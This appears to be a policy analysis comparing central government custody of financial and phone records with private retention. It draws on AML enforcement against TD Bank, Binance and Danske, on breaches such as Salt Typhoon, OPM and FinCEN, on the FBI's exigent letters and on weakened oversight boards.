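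Three laundering networks moved more than 670 million dollars through the bank. Da Ying Sze ran the largest. He deposited cash into accounts in other people's names, sometimes more than a million dollars in a day, and gave bank employees more than 57,000 dollars in gift cards. When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Branches sent internal warnings, but the compliance department was understaffed and told some branches to stop sending them.

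The second network moved about 123 million dollars, using at least five shell companies that claimed to trade in jewellery and precious metals. In 2011 the bank had switched off a monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly for a short time. That scenario would have raised about 161 alerts on the network's main account. The third network deposited money in US accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD employees opened accounts and issued cards for launderers who used this method, usually for bribes of 50 to 2,500 dollars an account.

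The bank had what it called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow. It spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 per cent. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that the bank knowingly spent about a tenth of what its peers did, and that managers rejected changes to some scenarios if those changes would produce more alerts. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings, including the comparison with its peers.

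The Justice Department, FinCEN and two bank regulators credited some of their penalties against each other's, and Fortune (2024) puts the combined total at 3.1 billion dollars. That is about 16 months of profit at the bank's 2023 rate. The bank also accepted five years of probation and two outside monitors, one for three years and one for four, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

Another penalty, a cap on growth, may matter more to a bank that wants to expand. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, barred TD's US banks from growing larger than they were in September 2024 until they fix the problems. Under its *Consent Order* (2024), the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7 per cent if they miss the deadline, and by up to 7 per cent more in each further year.

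### Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, often didn't collect the kind of records that TD Bank had but didn't check. It served US customers without registering with FinCEN. Until August 2021, most people could open an account with only an email address, so an investigator with a valid subpoena might have got nothing else.

FinCEN found that Binance had never filed a suspicious activity report and had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, including payments linked to ransomware, terrorist groups and child sexual abuse material. American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* adds that customers in Iran took part in 1.1 million or more of the exchange's transactions, with a total value above $898 million.

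In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to failing to register and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act and US sanctions law, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme (IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023)). The company agreed to pay about $4.3 billion, which Shearman's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange's AML-Related Violations* divides into a $1.8 billion criminal fine and $2.5 billion in forfeiture. FinCEN announced a penalty of $3.4 billion and the Treasury's sanctions office one of $968 million, but these largely overlap with the Justice Department's $4.3 billion total.

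Zhao resigned and agreed to a $50 million fine. Binance accepted a three-year monitor under its plea deal (*Binance Pleads Guilty and Pays $4.3B Fine*, 2023) and a five-year one under its settlement with the Treasury (CoinDesk, 2023).

A judge sentenced Zhao to four months in prison in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The pardon does not cover the company, whose guilty plea stands. In September 2025, press reports said Binance was negotiating with the Justice Department to end its monitor's term early. If the monitors serve their full terms, one will leave in 2027 and the other in 2029.

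### Danske Bank

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, had a branch in Estonia that ran a profitable business serving customers abroad, many of them in Russia. Employees helped these customers hide behind shell companies. The branch needed American banks to handle payments in dollars, and it sent 160 billion dollars through them between 2008 and 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*.

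Before opening or keeping accounts for Danske, the American banks asked what checks it made, how it monitored payments and who its customers were. By February 2014 Danske knew that some of the Estonian customers looked like criminals and that the branch's controls were inadequate, but it kept giving the American banks false answers. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about 2.06 billion dollars, with credit for about 850 million in payments to other authorities.

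The conviction was therefore for deceiving American banks, not for failing to file reports. A bank in Estonia reports suspicious payments to Estonian authorities, while the duty to file a SAR with FinCEN fell on the American banks that handled the dollars.

Not all of the 160 billion was criminal money. In 2018, an inquiry commissioned by the bank found that a large part of the roughly 200 billion that flowed through the branch had suspicious origins, according to OCCRP's *Danske Bank Agrees to Pay $2B in Money-Laundering Fines* (2022), an article from a network of investigative journalists.

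The case shows how one firm's lie can mislead another that is trying to follow the rules. BIS's new rule on data centres has a similar weakness, because the exporter relies on the data centre's own account of its customers.

### How long the failures lasted

It is hard to give any of these failures a single discovery date, because employees usually knew long before officials did. The table gives the earliest date by which someone with the power to stop the failure clearly knew of it.

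| Failure | Began | Discovered | Delay | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most payments unmonitored at TD Bank | About 2011 | About early 2024 | About 13 years | A bank regulator |
| Jewellery network at TD Bank | March 2021 | April 2022 | 13 months | Law enforcement |
| Bribed staff at TD Bank | By November 2019 | October 2023 | About 4 years | Law enforcement, by arresting one of them |
| Missing checks and reports at Binance | August 2017 | By May 2021 | Under 4 years | US investigators |
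| Suspect customers at Danske's Estonian branch | 2007 | By February 2014 | About 7 years | A whistleblower, auditors and regulators |

The Binance date is when the press first reported a federal investigation, which must have begun earlier. The Danske date is when the head office knew of the problems at its Estonian branch. Customers could keep using the branch after that, and the scandal became public only in 2018, according to Retail Banker International. Willkie's *Danske Bank reaches $2 billion global AML settlement* (2022) reports that the whistleblower's complaint led to an internal investigation and then to disclosures to the authorities.

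TD Bank employees had known about the gaps almost from the start. In 2012 a senior manager rejected a monitoring scenario that some of them had proposed for domestic clearing-house payments. In 2019 the bank's own analysts described the Colombian withdrawals, recommended looking for corrupt insiders and listed the branches involved, two of which later employed people who took part. The bank adopted none of their recommendations over the next 18 months, partly because managers worried about the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

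These were among the worst failures uncovered, so a typical lapse may be shorter. But the table also leaves out any firm whose failures nobody has noticed.

### Why a firm might not look

A bank that looks harder for launderers pays for the staff and software, and the search may find nothing. If it does find suspicious activity, the bank has more reports to write and may have to close accounts that earn it money. When the jewellery network became a customer, TD's sales staff noted that its cash made the relationship "so lucrative", and the bank waived some of the network's fees.

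Suppose a firm gains *g* dollars a year by skipping its checks, counting the wages it saves and the customers it keeps. If the authorities always catch such firms after *t* years, the penalty has to exceed *gt* to leave the firm worse off. If they catch only a share *p* of them, the penalty has to exceed *gt*/*p* to deter a firm that compares the expected penalty with its gain.

FinCEN's findings against TD Bank cover about 12 years, so the $3.1 billion penalty comes to about $258 million a year. FinCEN doesn't say how much the bank saved, so we can't tell whether the penalty exceeded the gain. If the bank had expected a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have deterred it only if it gained less than about $129 million a year.

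This treats the bank as one person, but the shareholders who paid in 2024 weren't the people who had kept the budget flat. The two executives in charge of the programme had listed the flat budget as an achievement in their annual self-assessments.

Penalties against other banks apparently had little effect on TD either. In February 2018 another US bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were missing suspicious payments. A senior TD compliance officer told colleagues that TD ran such tests for every scenario. TD had almost stopped by then, and it tested only one of about 40 scenarios over the next five years.

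Firms can fail to keep records or report even when officials examine them regularly. The OCC examined TD Bank every year and had repeatedly criticised the bank's monitoring since 2013, when it and FinCEN fined the bank $37.5 million for missing about $900 million of suspicious activity in a Florida fraud. Too little checking probably was a problem at Binance, which had no regular examiner because it hadn't registered.

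Examiners relied partly on what the bank told them. In 2015 the OCC told TD to watch high-risk customers more closely. In each examination from 2017 to 2019, the bank replied that the new scenarios were in development, but it never finished them. In 2021 it told examiners that it was monitoring Zelle, citing the two scenarios that hardly ever worked. In 2019 a committee of executives learned that the bank had never assessed the risk of 1.6 million customers. The committee recommended leaving them unassessed and discussed how to "align on messaging to regulators".

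### Would a central database have helped?

If the government had collected the records itself, it wouldn't have had to wait for these firms to notice anything. But a firm that neglects its checks is also likely to send bad data. TD Bank is good evidence of this, because banks already send currency transaction reports (CTRs) to a central database.

A bank must name the person who brings in the cash as well as the account holder. TD's form came with the account holder's details already filled in, and staff often didn't add the other person. Between June 2019 and February 2021, the bank filed 564 reports, covering about $413 million, that failed to name Sze as the person bringing in the cash. FinCEN says the false reports sent investigators after the wrong person. The bank also filed more than 4,000 CTRs late, and at one point nearly half of its batches failed to reach FinCEN.

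Other failures would have left a wider database wrong or incomplete. In June 2023 about 7 per cent of TD's outgoing international wires had "US" entered as the destination country, and staff thought the fault might be ten years old. Danske's shell companies would have appeared under the names of people who didn't really control them. Binance had no names to send for many of its customers.

But the objection is weaker for amounts, dates and account numbers, which a bank has to get right to do business. TD's ledgers recorded the 18.3 trillion dollars of payments that nobody monitored. If the government had received those entries, its software could have searched for accounts that took in large sums of cash and quickly sent them on. The software wouldn't have needed the customer's true name to find the jewellery network, whose main account received 122 million dollars in cash and passed on almost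 all of it.

A copy of every large international payment would have shown American officials that billions of dollars were passing through Danske's small Estonian branch. Officials could also have learned something from the fact that Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world, had filed no suspicious activity reports. However, a firm that won't register is unlikely to obey an order to send its records.

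A central database also helps only if someone uses it. The reports on Sze's network named the wrong person but gave FinCEN the accounts, branches and sums, and the deposits still went on for about 20 months. FinCEN also received nearly 2,000 CTRs, covering more than $85 million, about a Pennsylvania company that claimed to be a travel agency. The bank never reported the company's cash dealings as suspicious, and there is no sign that the CTRs alone prompted anyone to look. Agencies open only a small share of CTRs, so a government that collected every payment might well have missed these customers too.

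The bad-data objection therefore holds for identity, which investigators most need for an arrest, but mostly doesn't hold for patterns. A central database could have reduced the delay by letting someone outside the bank notice the gaps, but the bank would still have had a duty to find out who was depositing the money.

### A lighter hand since 2025

The US has since become more lenient towards companies, especially cryptocurrency firms. In March 2025 Trump pardoned BitMEX, another exchange, and its founders, after all of them had pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act. In April the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges for their customers' actions or for unknowingly breaking regulations, and to focus on people who defraud investors or use cryptocurrency for serious crimes. In May its criminal division said it would require outside monitors less often and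 review the existing ones.

Prosecutors have kept pursuing individuals in the TD case. Appel (2026) reports that Wilfredo Aquino, a former assistant branch manager in New York who had helped Sze's network, pleaded guilty in January 2026. Such cases may deter branch staff from taking bribes but do little to change the incentives of executives who set compliance budgets.

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to reserve significant action for "significant or systemic failures" would probably still have allowed such action against TD Bank. But it would give regulators less reason to act on early signs of trouble, and TD had several. In 2013 the OCC found that the bank needed proper procedures for adding new scenarios to its transaction monitoring, and in 2020 the bank's own auditors found that it still didn't have them.

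## Which model is more exposed to breaches?

A firm that neglects its duties leaves investigators short of records, but hackers can steal any records that are kept. Since 2014, hackers have taken very large collections from both American phone companies and the US government. Counting the thefts on each side can't show which model is safer, because companies far outnumber agencies and neither discloses every break-in. Individual cases better show how much one break-in can expose.

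### Thefts from phone companies

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials tie to the Chinese government. Its intrusions into American phone companies became public in autumn 2024. That November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several of the companies to get customers' call records. The hackers also reached the private messages of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, according to LB.ua's *ФБР виявило масштабну атаку китайських хакерів на телекомунікаційні компанії у США* (2024), a Ukrainian account of an Associated Press report.

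The hackers also sought information that US law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders. The official statement refers to "copying" this information, while Ukrainska Pravda's *ФБР викрило масштабну китайську кібершпигунську операцію проти американських урядовців* (2024) describes an attempt to copy it. Neither names the systems involved. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, had reported that the hackers got into lawful-access systems, the equipment or software companies use to give authorities data under a legal order. The official statement is consistent with that report, but the hackers could also have found the information in ordinary legal files, where phone companies may keep court orders.

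Estimates of the scale are less precise. Mail.ru's *NYT*, a Russian summary of a *New York Times* report, dates the campaign's start to 2019 and says it affected more than 80 countries and may have exposed data on nearly every American. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, said she couldn't imagine that any American had escaped, which is a judgement about the campaign's size rather than a count of stolen records.

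In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, tried to use the 1994 wiretapping law to regulate network security. The law requires carriers to help officials with legal authority to intercept calls or obtain call data, and prohibits interception without that authority. The Commission concluded that carriers must therefore protect their networks from intruders, and proposed requiring them to certify their security plans every year. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, supported the ruling, while industry representatives asked the Commission to reconsider it.

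In November 2025, under a new chairman, the Commission withdrew the ruling by two votes to one. The majority thought the ruling misread the law and pointed to improvements the carriers had volunteered to make. The legal objection has some merit, because the law's security section is about interceptions on a carrier's own premises, and the ruling stretched it to cover the whole network. Carriers still have an older duty to take reasonable measures to protect customers' call data, but that duty was in force throughout the Salt Typhoon campaign.

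In the other large theft of 2024, hackers broke into a data storage account instead of a phone network. In April they copied AT&T's records of calls and texts from its account with Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other firms. The records covered nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, about 110 million, mostly for May to October 2022. They showed which numbers each customer had been in contact with, how often, and the total length of the calls. Some also identified cell towers. The files didn't include names, but the owners of many phone numbers are easy to find online.

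The hackers had used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of Snowflake customers who did not require a second proof of identity. Mandiant, a security firm, counted about 165 organisations that the hackers might have reached this way. The federal billing rule makes carriers keep toll records for 18 months, but nearly all of AT&T's stolen records were older than that, so the rule doesn't explain why they were still stored. *Wired* reported that AT&T paid a hacker about $370,000 to delete the data, but other copies may exist.

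### Thefts from the government

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran background checks on federal staff and contractors, found that hackers had stolen files on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for a check, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. Applicants must describe their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, which, unlike passwords, can't be changed.

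One store held the files of almost everyone the agency had checked since 2000, so a single intrusion was enough to expose them. The hackers got in with a contractor's login details. The agency had spotted an intruder in March 2014 and thought it had cleared its network that May, but a second intruder was already inside. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, although the Obama administration never formally accused it.

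More recently, the FBI lost staff records. In September 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed to have taken data on the bureau's employees and job applicants. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the data identified analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance.

An earlier FBI breach bears more directly on access on demand. On 17 February 2026 the bureau began investigating abnormal log entries on an unclassified system. In a notice reviewed by the Associated Press (2026), it told members of Congress that the system held identifying details of people under investigation and "returns from legal process", the data officials receive after serving an order, such as logs of calls to and from particular phone lines. The hackers had exploited the infrastructure of a vendor, a commercial internet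 provider. The FBI later classed the breach as a "major incident" under federal law, according to *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026).

The FBI has not publicly named a culprit. Thomas reports that several outlets identified China as the suspect, citing officials and congressional sources. In *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) cite one unnamed source for the claim that the FBI used the system to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. If that is right, the system was more sensitive than the examples in the notice suggest. The reporters found no clear link to Salt Typhoon. By April the bureau had not said publicly how much data the hackers reached or how long they had been in the system.

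On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used Artex, an open-source AI tool that automates stages of an attack, to break into three more government systems. These were an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and a system at the Agriculture Department. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*, US officials had become "more confident" about the Chinese link, but it was still unclear how serious the breaches were. No agency had publicly confirmed who was responsible, and China's embassy denounced the claims as disinformation.

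Officials have confirmed much less than the newspaper reported. The intelligence director's office said only that there had been no disruption to classified systems or critical capabilities, according to International Business Times UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). The FBI declined to comment on the National Crime Information Center, which police nationwide search for fugitives, missing people, criminal histories and stolen property. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) attributes news of that breach to an unnamed person, though President Trump acknowledged it in an interview, calling it "not good".

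Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI had also warned about Artex in November, but without connecting it to these breaches or to China. CISA's alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), doesn't name a country either, but it confirms that the agency had responded to numerous intrusions with tools of this kind at federal agencies, in state and local government, and at critical infrastructure organisations.

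### The break-in at FinCEN

Hackers have also gained access to systems at FinCEN, the agency that runs the central database of bank reports. On 24 November 2026 FinCEN disclosed unauthorised access to "a limited subset of its systems" and took some of them offline. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators had so far seen no sign that the hackers got into its databases of bank reports and company owners. Eurasia Review's *Money Moves Faster Than The Warning* (2026) traces that finding to an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. FinCEN had not confirmed whether the hackers took anything.

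The Cato Institute's *FinCEN’s Holiday Hack* goes further and calls the channel through which banks send reports in bulk the hackers' primary target. FinCEN hasn't confirmed this. It did extend deadlines for banks that were using the channel on 18 November, which shows a disruption but not a theft. If hackers did read suspicious activity reports as banks sent them, the secrecy of those reports would make it hard to warn the victims. A phone company can write to its customers after a theft, but FinCEN could hardly tell the woman with the cash deposits that a thief now knows what her bank suspects.

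The incident also showed how a central database can fail without losing data. Hummingbird, a company that sends reports for banks, found on 18 November that it could no longer deliver them in bulk. The reports stayed in its queue, where investigators couldn't read them. FinCEN gave the affected banks until 30 December to file and kept a phone line open for urgent cases.

Some breaches come from people with authorized access. CoinDesk's *How FinCEN Became a Honeypot for Sensitive Personal Data* discusses the leak of more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports, which BuzzFeed News and its partners used in 2020 to expose how big banks handled dubious payments. A senior FinCEN adviser had passed reports to a journalist and was sentenced to six months in prison in 2021. The stories were in the public interest, but the reports contain unproven suspicions about people who may never be charged. Bank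 staff can leak reports too, but they can't look up what every other bank has filed.

### The list of people under suspicion

Access on demand creates a sensitive record of its own. When a detective serves an order on the woman's bank, the bank has a document showing that she is under investigation, and the police soon have a file of her payments. A thief who steals everybody's payments still has to work out which customers matter. A thief who steals the orders knows at once whom the police are interested in, and a foreign spy service could learn which of its agents the FBI has noticed. (With compute records, the list would show which buyers export officials suspect.)

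Salt Typhoon broke into phone companies and went after information about court-ordered requests, and the February hackers reached the FBI system that stores the companies' responses. That system held data about particular people under legal orders, so it wasn't a central database in the sense used here. Leaving bulk records with companies would not have prevented the FBI breach.

A central database produces a similar list, a log of what officials have searched for, but only the government holds it. With access on demand, every company that receives a request has a copy of it. Section 314(a) is an extreme case, since FinCEN sends the same names to about 14,000 financial institutions. A company could delete a request after answering it, though it may want to keep proof that it had a legal reason to release the data.

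### Twenty firms or one database

Suppose that twenty firms each hold 5 per cent of the records in some category. Each firm has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of a breach in which hackers steal all its records. The alternative is a central database that holds all the records and has the same annual risk.

The expected loss is the sum of each store's share of the records multiplied by its risk of a breach. For the 20 firms, each with 5 per cent of the records and a 5 per cent annual risk, that is 20 × 5% × 5%, or 5 per cent of the records a year. For the database it is 100% × 5%, also 5 per cent. A customer who deals with only one firm therefore has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing her records under either model.

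The chance of at least one breach in a year is 64 per cent for the twenty firms, because the chance that all of them escape is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. For the database it is 5 per cent. But only the database could realistically lose everything at once. The chance of hackers breaching all twenty firms in one year is about one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

| Arrangement | Expected share of records stolen a year | Chance of at least one breach | Chance of losing everything |
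|---|---|---|---|
| One database at 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Twenty firms at 5% each | 5% | 64% | Practically none |
| Twenty weaker firms at 10% each | 10% | 88% | Practically none |
| Twenty firms at 5%, plus a shared vendor at 2% | 6.9% | 65% | 2% |
| Twenty firms at 5%, plus a full government copy at 5% | 9.75% | 66% | 5% |

If the firms are weaker than the government, splitting the records among them increases the average yearly loss. With a 10 per cent chance of a breach each, the firms together lose twice as much as the database in an average year. The database loses more if it is the weaker one, perhaps because a store with everybody's records attracts the most capable hackers. Nobody has good figures for either risk. The background-check theft is a reason not to assume that agencies protect records better, since the personnel office's inspector general had criticised its security for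 years.

Splitting the records among firms helps less if the firms share a vendor. If all twenty firms keep a copy with the same cloud company, and hackers have a 2 per cent chance of using it to reach every customer, the chance of losing everything rises from practically nothing to 2 per cent. The AT&T theft came close to this pattern, because the same method worked against many Snowflake customers, although the weakness was in how those customers protected their accounts. The FBI's warning about Artex describes another case, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). An attack on users of one cloud-backup service led to unauthorised sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 customers' systems, though the number of successful thefts may be much smaller.

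AI tools may undermine the assumption that breaches at different firms are independent, even where the firms share no vendor. CISA says these tools let hackers attack more organisations faster, without changing their methods or the weaknesses they look for. A gang that once had time to attack two of the twenty firms might now try the same method on all of them in one weekend. That would raise each firm's risk and make several thefts at once more likely. A central database faces the same tools, but hackers already had strong reasons to attack it.

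Keeping a copy on both sides has the highest expected loss in the table, except for the weaker firms, whose loss is slightly higher. It combines the many small break-ins of the split system with the database's chance of losing everything. Currency transaction reports work this way, though FinCEN has only a small part of what banks hold. If the government's copy covered a tenth of the records, the expected loss would be about 5.5 per cent instead of 9.75. However, one stolen suspicious activity report may do more damage than a thousand stolen records of ordinary payments.

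The example also uses firms of equal size, which few industries have. Three carriers serve most American mobile customers, and one theft from AT&T exposed records of nearly all its mobile customers. With three equal firms, each with a 5 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach falls to 14 per cent. The chance of losing everything is one in 8,000, still far lower than the one in twenty for a single database, but each theft takes a third of the records.

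The choice depends most on whether harm grows in proportion to the number of records stolen. Harm from identity theft probably does, roughly, since each victim suffers separately. A foreign spy service may gain much more from a complete set than from its parts, because it can trace contacts from one person to the next without gaps. If harm rises with the square of the share stolen, the expected harm from the single database is about ten times that from the twenty firms. Each firm's yearly breach risk would have to reach about 20 per cent for the expected harms to be equal.

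If the government sends its full list of suspects to all twenty firms and keeps its own copy, there are 21 places to steal the whole list. The chance that someone steals it in a given year is 66 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a central database. If the government sent each name only to the firm likely to have that person's records, each firm would hold about a twentieth of the names. If firms also deleted each request after two weeks, a thief would usually find only the latest ones, unless he stayed inside the network and collected them as they arrived. The Salt Typhoon hackers could have done this during the five years before anyone discovered them.

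## Which model is easier to oversee?

Unlike hackers, officials with access to records can misuse them without breaking in. Supporters of private retention argue that a company makes such misuse harder because its staff see every request, its lawyers can refuse or go to court, and it can publish how many requests it received. Google, for example, made the police in *Chatrie* cut their list of phones from 19 to nine. An official who searches a government database doesn't need anyone outside the government to cooperate.

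### The FBI's exigent letters

This argument assumes that companies will object to improper requests. Between 2003 and 2006, three phone companies instead helped the FBI get around the rules.

After the September 11 attacks, the FBI arranged for a phone company's fraud analyst to work in its New York office. The analyst at first supplied call records in response to grand jury subpoenas, and later in response to "exigent letters", in which agents asked for records immediately and promised a subpoena afterwards. The practice then moved to FBI headquarters, where employees of three phone companies worked in a new unit and could search their companies' databases from their desks, according to *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010).

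The unit sent at least 722 exigent letters about more than 2,000 phone numbers. In most of them, agents cited urgent circumstances and claimed to have already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. Often there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena. A national security letter required a lawyer's review and a senior official's signature, but an exigent letter required no review.

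Agents also asked for records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone and on post-it notes. In a "sneak peek", a phone company employee looked up a number and described the records or let the agent read the screen. One FBI official compared it to "having the ATM in your living room". In two leak investigations, the FBI obtained reporters' phone records without the attorney general's approval, although its own rules required it. One set of those records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

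The companies' employees had become part of the unit. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2010) found that they had FBI email accounts, attended staff meetings and went to happy hours with the agents. One analyst kept an email folder called "TEAM USA", and another made a desktop shortcut that produced exigent letters, which he gave to FBI staff to sign. The employees told investigators they cared only that some legal process followed eventually. The review found that only 77 of the 722 letters gave a date range, yet the companies kept answering them.

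Fine blamed much of the abuse on the shared office and poor supervision. A company should therefore be a better check if its staff work in their own building and send requests to the company's lawyers. The FBI had moved the phone employees out by early 2008, but the *New York Times* reported in 2013 that the government was paying AT&T for a similar arrangement, with employees placed in drug investigation units.

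Private custody did help oversight in one way. The FBI didn't require its staff to keep copies of the letters, so the inspector general got the count from the phone companies. Nobody could count the sneak peeks, because often neither the FBI nor the companies had recorded them.

The FBI's lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004, but instead of ending it, they helped issue national security letters to cover records the FBI already had. The companies didn't end it either. It ended after the inspector general's first report in March 2007, and the FBI later deleted its records on nearly a fifth of the phone numbers involved.

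### Why firms seldom refuse

The phone companies had little reason to refuse. The FBI was paying them under contracts that, until late 2006, only its procurement lawyers had reviewed. Phone companies also need the Federal Communications Commission's approval for licences and many mergers, and banks want to satisfy their examiners. Joseph Nacchio, former chief executive of the phone company Qwest, claimed that the NSA withheld contracts after he refused a request in 2001. This is weak evidence, because he made the claim while fighting insider-trading charges, of which a jury convicted him, but a large contractor would still worry about losing contracts.

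Legal immunity makes it safer for companies to comply with government demands. After the press revealed that phone companies had helped with warrantless surveillance following September 11, customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity, and courts dismissed the suits. Some immunity is fair, because a company shouldn't have to pay damages for obeying an order that looked valid. But if a company faces no liability for complying, only its principles or its reputation give it a reason to resist.

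A gag order removes much of a company's reputational reason to challenge a demand for records, since customers can't reward it for a fight they don't know about. When the surveillance court reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in August 2013, Judge Claire Eagan noted that no company had ever challenged one of the orders, although the law let them. The first phone company to do so, reportedly Verizon, brought its challenge in January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made the programme public. It lost.

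Gag rules also limit what companies can publish. Under a 2015 law, companies can report the number of national security demands they receive only in bands, such as 0 to 499. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023.

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, resisted and won. In 2004 he received a national security letter demanding a customer's records, with a gag that barred him from telling almost anyone. He sued anonymously with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. The FBI withdrew its demand in 2006 and never got the records. In 2008 an appeals court held that the government must go to court to defend a gag if the recipient objects, and Congress wrote a similar rule into law in 2015. Merrill's own gag did not fully end until that year, 11 years after the letter arrived.

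Yahoo, a far bigger company, fought an order for foreigners' communications in 2007 and lost in the surveillance court. It complied after the government sought fines of $250,000 a day. The cases ended differently because the law favoured Merrill and not Yahoo. A company that objects can get a judge to examine a demand, but it can't protect records that the law lets the government have.

### The case for one store

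One practical advantage of central custody is that an auditor has only one place to look. FinCEN sends its section 314(a) requests to nearly 14,000 institutions, and no agency could check how each of them handles a request. A single database can apply the same access rules to every user, block searches that lack a stated reason, and keep one log.

The FBI's searches of communications collected under Section 702 give some support to this argument. The collection targets particular foreigners, so the store isn't strictly a central database, but the government holds and searches it in the same way. The FBI searched it for Americans' information more than 57,000 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Nobody could produce such figures for the sneak peeks. Congress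 tightened the rules in 2024, after the FBI admitted improper searches about the January 2021 Capitol riot and the 2020 racial justice protests.

However, the counts depend on what officials define as a search. Reason's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a commentary that favours the programme, reports 98.5 per cent compliance with the FBI's newest search rules. It also describes a menu that let agents narrow their results to particular people, some of whom might be American. The FBI did not at first count using this menu as a separate search. The Justice Department later decided that it should, and the system now records it as one.

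Central control of access also fails if nobody maintains the list of users. Nearly 21,500 employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took offers to resign after a period of paid leave. An inspector general found that in June 2025 about 17,000 of them still had access to the agency's network while on leave, and about 14,000 could still open at least one sensitive system, according to FedScoop's *IRS systems were accessible to thousands of staffers on leave, watchdog finds*. By August the IRS had cut off more than 15,000 people from the network, but only about 6,000 from the sensitive systems. Still, one audit found a problem affecting thousands of users, which would have been much harder if thousands of firms had held the records.

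### How strong are the watchdogs?

The case for central custody depends on auditors who are willing and able to criticise the agency. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which then had five members, told the government that its phone records programme was illegal. In January 2025 the White House told the Board's three Democrats to resign and then dismissed them. That left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department in President Trump's first term. The Board needs three members to finalise policy recommendations or start new inquiries, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

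Williams was still the only member named on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page in late November 2026. Staff have continued to publish under a policy that the full Board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. In an April 2026 report on Section 702, they praised the programme and warned that the FBI might now be searching its data for Americans too rarely. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, dismissed the report as one member's view. In another report, staff criticised how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, but their concern was the FBI's effectiveness, not intrusions on privacy.

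Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued, and a judge ruled in their favour in May 2025. The judge found that dismissal at will was incompatible with the Board's design as a nonpartisan, expert body, though the law doesn't expressly forbid it (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling while it considered the case. It heard arguments in November 2026, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

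The members' chances look worse since June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop a president from dismissing a Federal Trade Commission member without cause. The reasoning covers agencies with significant executive power, and the Court has since let a similar ruling on the National Labor Relations Board stand (National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026)). The privacy board mostly investigates and advises, so a court could treat it differently. If the court doesn't, a president will be able to dismiss any privacy board member who criticises an agency's searches.

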